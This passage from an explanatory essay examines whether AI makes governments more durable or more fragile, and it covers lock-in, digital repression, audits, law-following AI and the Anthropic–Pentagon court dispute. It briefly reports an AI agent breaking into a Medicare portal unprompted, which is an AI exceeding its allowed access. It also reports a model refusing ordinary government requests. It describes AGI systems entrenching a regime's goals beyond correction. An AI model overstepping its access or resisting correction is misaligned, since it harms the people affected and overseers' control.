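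All this rests on very few cases, and Caplan says the collapse of the Soviet bloc effectively counts as one observation. Tarvia also isn't totalitarian, which matters because authoritarian governments, which want obedience more than belief, have often lasted a long time without AI. Many provide a reasonable standard of living, so their officials are less likely to lose faith when they travel abroad.

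### Could AI preserve a government's goals forever?

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) describe how technology might remove the need for successors altogether. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people can. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The founders of a government record their goals in detail and store many copies. Computers can compare the copies and repair any that have changed.
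2. AGI systems built to pursue those goals run the police, the army and the economy, so the government doesn't depend on people who age, die or change their minds.
3. When something unexpected happens, the systems work out what the recorded goals imply.
4. The systems check one another, and replace any whose goals have drifted with a saved copy.
5. If no rival is strong enough to defeat this government, it could last for millions of years.

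This claim is about what would be possible, not what is likely. It assumes that developers can reliably give an AI the goals they intend, which they can't yet do, and that one government has already defeated or absorbed its rivals. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who had earlier relied on the idea of lock-in, calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*.

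This kind of error correction protects the system's goals but doesn't keep its information accurate. A thousand identical copies of the order "keep the depots full" won't help if the software counts a depot as full when it sends no report. Error correction would also preserve any mistake the founders made in the order itself.

But an AI capable of running a country for a million years would presumably have the depots inspected. The lock-in argument therefore applies to excellent AI, while the fragility argument applies to AI that is good enough for a government to rely on but still makes serious mistakes. Both could apply to the same country at different times.

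The political scientist Ian Bremmer expects roughly this sequence in the Oman Observer's *Can democracy survive AI?* (2025). About two decades ago he plotted countries' stability against their openness. Mature democracies are stable because they are open, and consolidated dictatorships because they are closed. Countries in between are more likely to break down under stress, so the curve looks like a J.

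Bremmer thinks the early internet helped open societies by giving citizens information and ways to organise, but that large datasets and AI now favour whoever controls them. He expects his J curve, which plots a country's stability against its openness, to flatten into a shallow U at first, with very closed and very open societies both becoming relatively more fragile. Later, as the technology improves and a few organisations control the best models, the curve could become an inverted J on which closed systems are the stable ones. He says societies can avoid this only if decentralised, open-source models win.

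Bremmer gives no data for this forecast and doesn't explain why closed states would become more fragile before becoming less so. One plausible reason is that governments without critics will rely on AI before it is reliable. He also treats stability as a single quantity. A dictatorship could count as more stable on his curve because nobody can overthrow it, even as its benefits office and grain reserve become more likely to fail.

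### Do digital dictatorships last longer?

The best available test is *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020), which combines six expert ratings into an index of digital repression. The ratings cover how far a government censors, monitors and shuts down social media, filters and shuts down the internet, and replaces social networks with ones it controls. The paper compares the index with 41 regime collapses between 2001 and 2017. In an average year, about 3.7 per cent of dictatorships fell.

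Dictatorships with more digital repression fell less often. A one-unit rise in the digital repression index, slightly more than a standard deviation, was associated with a drop of about 1.3 percentage points in the yearly risk of falling. If the risk were 2.4 per cent every year instead of 3.7, the chance of falling within a decade would be about 22 per cent instead of 31.

This comparison is between different countries, and a rich, well-organised ruling party may be good at both buying internet filters and staying in power. Frantz and colleagues adjusted for national income, regime type and the state's technical capacity, but they can't have captured everything. So they also looked at what happened when the same regime increased its digital repression, and found that the effect on its survival was close to zero. The difference between countries also stopped being statistically significant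 when they used two other standard methods.

They did find that more digital repression within a regime went with fewer protests, in line with the Chinese evidence on local unrest. Digital repression also went with more torture and political killing, so governments seem to have used digital tools alongside violence rather than in its place.

The index is a poor guide to whether any one regime will survive. Tunisia's old government had the third-highest average score in the study, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan, but protesters overthrew it in 2011. Belarus had one of the lowest scores, but its regime was still in power when the data ended in 2017.

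Forty-one collapses are too few to detect a modest effect reliably, so the study doesn't show that digital repression is useless to a ruler. It is also weak evidence about AI, because a government can get a high score by switching off the internet, and the data end before modern chatbots existed. *The Digital Dictators* (2020), an essay by the same researchers in *Foreign Affairs*, is subtitled "How Technology Strengthens Autocracy", a stronger claim than these results justify.

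Dictatorships have become longer-lived. The typical one governed for about a decade in the period from 1946 to 2000, and for almost 25 years in the period since. But many weaker dictatorships fell in the early 1990s, when the Cold War ended and they lost foreign support, and this may have left a sturdier group before anyone had much digital surveillance.

### When calm is a warning

A long calm may be a bad sign. In *The Calm Before the Storm* (2015), Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who studies risk, and Gregory Treverton, who chaired the US National Intelligence Council, argue that recent moderate disorder predicts a country's stability better than a long calm does. They compare Syria with Lebanon, which looked less safe in early 2011. One family had held power in Syria for four decades, and a police state controlled the economy. Lebanon had been through 15 years of civil war and the assassination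 of a former prime minister. By the end of 2013, civil war had killed more than 100,000 people in Syria, while Lebanon's rate of violent death that year was lower than Washington, D.C.'s.

Taleb and Treverton think Lebanon's disorder forced it to spread power among its religious groups and away from the centre, whereas Syria's rulers suppressed every small disturbance. They name five signs of fragility: centralised government, an undiversified economy, heavy debt, little political change and no record of surviving past shocks. AI-driven centralisation would directly add to two of these, centralised government and little political change.

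Syria, their central example, clearly met only some of their conditions for fragility. Its economy was fairly diversified, its foreign debt was low and its government had survived an uprising in 1982. Drought, the war in neighbouring Iraq and the rule of a religious minority also contributed to its collapse. Lebanon's resilience had limits. From 2019 its banks blocked most withdrawals and its currency lost more than nine-tenths of its value. Taleb told Knowledge at Wharton that Saudi Arabia's calm was also false and that the country would explode once the lid came off, but the Saudi monarchy has outlasted Assad.

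Whether suppression leads to revolt depends partly on whether anger builds up or fades. Suppose a government's mistakes create 10 units of anger each year, and people revolt when the total exceeds what the police can contain. The table compares ordinary police, who can contain 80 units, with police who have AI surveillance and can contain 150.

| | Ordinary police | Police with AI surveillance |
|---|---|---|
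| Anger never fades | Revolt in year 9 | Revolt in year 16, with nearly twice as much anger |
| A tenth of the anger fades each year | Revolt in year 16 | No revolt |

The government keeps making mistakes in both rows. If anger never fades, surveillance delays the revolt and makes it worse, as Taleb and Treverton would expect. If anger fades, the total never rises above 100 and the government lasts indefinitely, as Caplan would fear. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how quickly political anger fades in a country where people are afraid to express it.

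### What could still bring it down?

Even a government that stops every protest could fall in other ways. Coups toppled roughly a third of the dictatorships that fell from 1946 to 2000, and protests only 16 per cent, according to Frantz and colleagues. From 2001 to 2017, coups accounted for about 9 per cent of falls and protests for 23 per cent, the same share as elections. A ruler who used AI only to stop protests would address one of the main recent dangers, but coups could become common again.

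#### Succession

A system that obeys the head of state will obey whoever takes the title, so AI doesn't settle who comes next. It may make the fight for succession more bitter, because the winner gains control of everything at once. The founder could tell the system to block any change after his death, but his successor would then be unable to correct his mistakes. If the successor can correct them, he can also liberalise, as Gorbachev did. A reader of Caplan's summary on Econlib (2005) pointed out that democracies are very good at succession. They regularly hand power to people who dislike what their predecessors did.

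#### Splits among the elite

Automation leaves a ruler with fewer people to keep loyal, but makes each of them more important. When Tarvia replaced 10,000 police officers with 200 analysts, it became easier to pay and watch everyone, but also easier for a handful of analysts to cut off the police's information. The forum post *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* points out that automated forces would still need supply chains, maintenance and organisation. The people who provide these could strike or change sides, at least until machines can do their work too.

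#### War

A government with no domestic opposition can still lose a war, as Nazi Germany did. Frantz and colleagues left out regimes that foreign armies removed, such as Saddam Hussein's in Iraq, so their figures understate the total risk to a dictatorship. A centralised state may be an easier target if an attacker needs to disable only one data centre instead of a hundred offices. But bombing doesn't reliably bring governments down. Iran, for example, was still fighting months after American forces had struck 13,000 targets.

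#### Technical failure

A fault threatens the ruler most if it affects the police and the army. Tarvia's government survived the famine because its police system kept working. If the update that miscounted grain had also stopped the software from recognising rioters, the government might have fallen that winter.

Rulers will probably take more care of the systems that protect them than of other systems. They have good reasons to give the secret police a second data centre, spare staff and regular drills, but much weaker reasons to do the same for the benefits office. This is why a durable regime can so easily have fragile institutions. Caplan makes a similar point about information, arguing that a ruling party may accept more and worse disasters in exchange for control.

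#### How safe would a ruler have to be?

Suppose protest, elite plots, war and technical failure each have a 1 per cent chance of ending a government in any year. The government's total risk is then about 3.9 per cent a year, close to the real average for dictatorships, and it has an even chance of lasting about 17 years. If AI removes the threats from protest and plots, the risk falls to about 2 per cent a year and the government has an even chance of lasting about 34 years.

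That would be terrible for the people living under it, but far from permanent. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a government would need a total risk of falling of about 0.07 per cent a year, roughly a fiftieth of the actual average. It would have to nearly eliminate every threat, including war, which is why Caplan imagines a government with no serious rivals, as do Finnveden and colleagues. The calculation assumes a constant risk, but a government that kept learning how to protect itself could last longer.

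### What if governments adopt AI slowly?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection to both the fear of collapse and the fear of lasting dictatorship. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because they had to reorganise their buildings and work. A new AI model can appear in a few months, but organisations then have to turn it into a useful product, change their routines and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, governments will have years to find faults while they still have experienced staff.

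Events since then support them in some parts of government but not in others. Albania's AI minister still mainly helps citizens with paperwork, and the UAE has mostly been preparing for its AI agents.

Military use looks quite different, since the United States has already relied on Maven in a major war. Armies fear that a rival will move first, which may outweigh the caution one might expect in such dangerous work. AI surveillance also spread early. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* cites a Carnegie index that found it in at least 75 of 176 countries by 2019. Governments seem to have adopted AI faster for watching and fighting than for paying benefits, so AI would help a ruler stay in power before it changed how the ministries work.

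The limits on the speed of AI adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are also stronger in some countries than others. Regulators, courts and professional bodies slow adoption because they can block it. A government that has weakened them can adopt AI faster, but it will have fewer people to warn it that the system isn't ready.

Slow adoption of AI is a stronger reason to doubt that an AI-run dictatorship would last than to doubt that AI could make institutions fragile. A government that never needs successors would require AI far beyond today's, installed throughout the state. Much simpler automation can cause an institution to fail, as Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme did with only a formula and a department that wouldn't listen. A government can also lose the staff it would fall back on before the AI arrives. The US General Services Administration, for example, lost far more staff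 than its planned automation could replace.

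## Which safeguards would keep institutions able to correct mistakes?

The evidence is strongest for independent audits and rehearsed fallback procedures. Legal bans and rights to human review help where courts can enforce them against the government. A supplier's refusal to take part in surveillance or autonomous warfare is usually a weak protection, because the government can buy from another supplier.

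All of these safeguards cost something, and a determined government could get round any of them.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | How a government could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on some uses of AI | Surveillance that frightens critics | Police lose a tool that sometimes finds dangerous people | Call the use national security |
| Right to human review | A wrong decision about one person | Staff time | Give reviewers too little time or power |
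| Independent auditors and courts | Faults that a ministry misses or hides | Salaries, computers and security checks | Dismiss them or cut their budget |
| Comparison group handled by people | Small biases that nobody notices | Extra caseworkers, and slower answers for some claimants | Send the caseworkers only easy claims |
| Several suppliers | Dependence on one company | Duplicate contracts and training | Buy only from obedient companies |
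| Rehearsed fallback | An AI system that nobody dares switch off | Paying staff who seem idle | Cancel the rehearsals |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Loss of officials and soldiers who could refuse | Some mistaken refusals of lawful orders | Change the law or retrain the model |
| AI-assisted deliberation | Ministers who don't hear what citizens think | Organising it and acting on the results | Choose the questions and ignore the answers |

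### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a few uses of AI outright. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or more harshly than their behaviour justifies. For example, a city could not use such a score to refuse a child a school place because her parents had insulted the mayor online. The Act also bans using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime when the prediction is based purely on their profile or personality.

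Police may use live face recognition in public places only to search for missing people and victims of trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority has to approve each use, although in an emergency the police can start first and ask for approval within 24 hours.

These exceptions leave a government a lot of freedom. The Act doesn't cover military, defence or national security uses, so a security service could run a system that the police are banned from using. The ban on live recognition also doesn't stop police from filming a crowd and searching the recording later. And each country decides whether its public authorities can face fines.

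A legal ban on a use of AI may do little to deter a determined government, as Hungary showed in 2025. Its parliament passed a law that let the police prohibit the Budapest Pride march and use face recognition to identify people who attended. Civil rights groups argued that using face recognition this way would break the EU's AI Act. More than 100,000 people marched anyway, by the organisers' estimate.

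The Act also sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess benefit claims or asylum applications. Developers must test them and keep records, and trained people must be able to override them. These duties would help ministries like Tarvia's the most, but most are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026 for systems used in areas such as benefits and policing. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing high-risk systems comply.

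The delay was defensible because the technical standards developers were supposed to follow weren't ready. But ministries can keep buying and installing systems in the meantime, and record-keeping and an override are harder to add once a ministry depends on a system.

### The right to ask for a person

Since 2018, European data protection law has normally barred organisations from making decisions with serious effects on someone by purely automated means. When an exception applies, such as a national law that permits the decision, the person must still have safeguards, usually including the right to have a human review the decision and the right to contest it.

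A ministry can avoid rules on purely automated decisions by adding an official who signs everything. The EU's highest court partly closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score when it refuses a loan. By the same reasoning, a benefits system's output may count as an automated decision even if an official formally approves it.

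A reviewer also needs time, information and the authority to disagree. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 human oversight policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies can even do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use.

Even a good review process helps only the people who appeal. Suppose a biased system wrongly refuses 15,000 people a year, 5 per cent of them appeal, and 80 per cent of the appeals succeed. Reviewers would correct 600 decisions and leave 14,400 wrong. Requiring the ministry to publish every reversal and reopen similar cases would correct far more. Australia's welfare department avoided doing this when it kept losing Robodebt appeals.

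### Auditors who can look for themselves

An auditor who depends on the ministry for her figures can check only what the ministry shows her. To find a hidden fault in the ministry's claims system, she needs her own access to it so that she can run thousands of test claims. She also needs her own AI tools to search the records, because a person who reads 100 files a month can't keep up with software that decides 12,000 claims a day. Judges need similar help, or they will have to rely on the ministry's experts to explain the system.

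There is good evidence that audits work, though it comes from road building. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages about to build roads. Normally, the government audited about 4 per cent of such projects. Olken arranged for some villages, chosen at random, to be told in advance that they would certainly be audited. Engineers then dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what the roads should have cost. The share of spending that went missing was about 8 percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit. Inviting more villagers to meetings about the project made little difference on average.

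The auditors in that experiment worked for the central government and checked on villages. Auditing the central government itself is harder, because it can remove the auditors. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Long fixed terms and budgets set by parliament make auditors harder to remove, but a government with a loyal parliament can change both.

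#### A few claims for people to decide

A ministry could also send a random sample of claims to caseworkers who don't see what the software recommends. Suppose the caseworkers decide 600 of the 12,000 daily claims and refuse 10 per cent of those 600. If the software decides the rest in the same way but wrongly refuses an extra 1 in 200, its refusal rate will be 10.5 per cent. After three months, that gap would be about three times as large as chance alone would typically produce, so an auditor would have good reason to investigate.

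At 20 claims each, this takes 30 caseworkers. They would also keep practising the work and could train others if the ministry had to switch the software off. But the comparison can't reveal a mistake that the caseworkers and the software both make. If the rule itself is unlawful, as in Robodebt, caseworkers who follow it will agree with the software.

#### More than one supplier

Buying AI models from several companies protects a ministry against a supplier that raises its prices, goes bankrupt or builds a hidden loyalty into its model. It protects less well against ordinary errors, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes, probably because they are trained on much of the same text. Different companies may also resell the same underlying model. If the ministry gives three good models the same false total, all three will report that Tarvia's grain depots are full.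 A second source of facts, such as an inspector who visits the depots, would have helped more than a second model.

#### Practising without the system

A written plan for running a service by hand is of little use if nobody has tried it. A ministry could switch off its benefits system in one region for a day each year to learn which passwords, forms and skills it has lost. Claimants there would wait longer, and ministers would have to explain why they had slowed the service on purpose.

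Georgia's 2020 presidential election is an example of a fallback that worked. The state's voting machines produced paper ballots, which scanners counted. After the close result, officials recounted about five million ballots by hand. The recount confirmed that Joe Biden had won and turned up several thousand ballots that a few counties had missed. This was possible because Georgia had kept paper records and could find enough people to count them.

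### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI agents replace officials and soldiers, developers could train the agents to refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. They point out that today's models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so an agent could follow a broad body of law, including the core of constitutional and criminal law, rather than just the few laws that programmers would have translated into code under earlier proposals. They want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, much as it already does on companies.

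Courts can punish officials who break the law, and the fear of punishment makes other officials hesitate to do the same. Software doesn't fear punishment, so an AI system doing an official's work would hesitate only if it were designed to.

There is little evidence yet that developers can make agents obey the law reliably. In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal without being told to, which would be a crime in most countries if a person did it deliberately. Obeying the law is harder still in cases where an act isn't plainly illegal.

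The harder problem is deciding what the law requires. Suppose a Tarvian minister tells an AI agent to cancel the passports of 3,000 protest organisers under an emergency decree, and no court has ruled on whether the decree is valid. The agent could do one of three things:

1. It could ask the justice ministry, but then the government would be judging its own order.
2. It could rely on its own reading of the constitution. But that reading depends on its training, so the developer would have a large influence on the answer.
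3. It could wait for a court. This is the best answer if the court is independent and quick, but a foreign enemy could exploit the delay in wartime.

A sensible design might let the agent act when a mistake would be easy to reverse, and require it to wait for a judge otherwise. Somebody would still have to decide which mistakes are easy to reverse. The design would also work only if the government were willing to buy an agent that can refuse, and the American government has recently punished a company over something similar.

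### Anthropic against the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

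In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

#### What each side said

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The company also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can already buy bulk data legally, so a promise to stay within the law might allow much of what Anthropic feared. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

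Defence secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. In his view, those decisions belong to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Officials also feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

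The two sides also disagreed about one actual operation. Media reports in the court record identified it as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation in a conversation with a software vendor. Nobody disputes that Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

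#### From ultimatum to appeal

The dates below come mainly from the California court's order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A "supply chain risk" is a legal label that lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of its systems and contracts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he will label it a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without limits |
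| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally labels Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws |
| 26 March | A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocks the measures before her |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refuses to suspend the label under the second law |
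| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing |

Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the label, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote "we are very close here".

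Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, violating the company's right to free speech. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no sign that Anthropic would do so. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings nobody can fully inspect. She did not dispute the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers, and had already stated in her March order that it did not have to use Claude and was free to switch to another company by lawful means (Lin, 2026).

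The other law is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that Anthropic's conduct met this definition because the company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges accepted that the company had "noble intentions", as RedState reports, but considered its motives irrelevant. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it had campaigned for AI regulation.

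The majority pointed out that Claude had sometimes refused government requests. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention are weak evidence about military use, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the Pentagon can't test every situation in advance, so it had some reason to worry about unforeseen refusals.

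According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now apply the supply chain risk label to any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith. The article notes that even a software company's ability to cut off a customer for not paying could now count as a supply chain risk.

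Both rulings stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures. A spokesperson told MeriTalk that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Anthropic has asked the appeal court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government says the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. He based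 this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

The appeal ruling is also a problem for law-following AI. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it, the Pentagon might be able to exclude a supplier whose model refuses illegal orders. The government could avoid this by requesting such a model in the contract, but a government that planned to give illegal orders would have no reason to do so.

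### Is a supplier's refusal a check or a power of its own?

Like a reluctant official, an AI supplier can sometimes make a government stop and explain itself. The dispute with Anthropic revealed the Pentagon's plans for AI, so Congress and the public could debate them. Surveillance law also tends to lag behind technology, so a company that knows what its model can do may see a danger before legislators do.

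But voters didn't elect Amodei and can't remove him, and the next company to refuse may have worse reasons. In 2022 Elon Musk turned down a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, saying he didn't want his company to be complicit in a major escalation. Whether or not he was right, a private businessman's decision limited how Ukraine could defend itself.

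A supplier's refusal is a strong check on a government only when the supplier is hard to replace, which also gives the supplier a dangerous amount of power. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and the company's refusal doesn't seem to have stopped the Pentagon from using AI as it wished. If Tarvia's only supplier refused, the ministries would stop working, and the company could demand almost anything in return for restoring service.

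Limits that a company publishes before signing a contract are easier to defend than a right to approve each operation. The government can read them and choose another supplier, and the company can't change them in the middle of a war. This is partly why the two sides' disagreement about the December meeting matters. Michael described something close to an approval role, while Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restrictions on operations beyond its usage policy. It would be better still for Congress to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance, since voters can remove its members and courts can enforce its laws against every supplier.

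### Using AI to hear what citizens think

AI can also help citizens tell a government what they want. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It worked with small groups of people in Britain on questions such as whether to lower the voting age:

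1. Each person wrote down an opinion in private.
2. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system picked the one with the best overall support.
4. Each person criticised that statement, and the system wrote a revised one.

In a direct comparison, people preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within the groups also rose by about 8 percentage points. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms. More than 5,000 people took part, including members of a virtual citizens' assembly chosen to resemble the British population.

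The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't show that AI is better than a professional mediator. Group members didn't talk to one another, and no government had to act on what they wrote. The system didn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

A larger trial followed in early 2025, when residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county used an online platform to suggest ideas for the area's next 25 years and vote on one another's suggestions. Nearly 8,000 people took part and cast more than a million votes, and software from Jigsaw, a Google unit, summarised the results. Participants agreed on a large share of the ideas. But they volunteered, so they may not have been typical of residents. It is also easier to agree that a town needs better roads than to decide who should pay for them.

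Using AI may also discourage people from taking part. In a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) found that people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help to run it, and expected the discussion to be worse. People with a favourable view of AI were less reluctant, so a government that relied on such tools might hear mostly from them.

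Whoever runs the mediator can also influence the result. Tarvia's government could instruct its app to leave complaints about the police out of the draft, and each citizen might assume nobody else had made one. Publishing the original comments, with names removed, would let a newspaper or an opposition party summarise them with different software and compare the results. That wouldn't help if people were too afraid to write the complaints.
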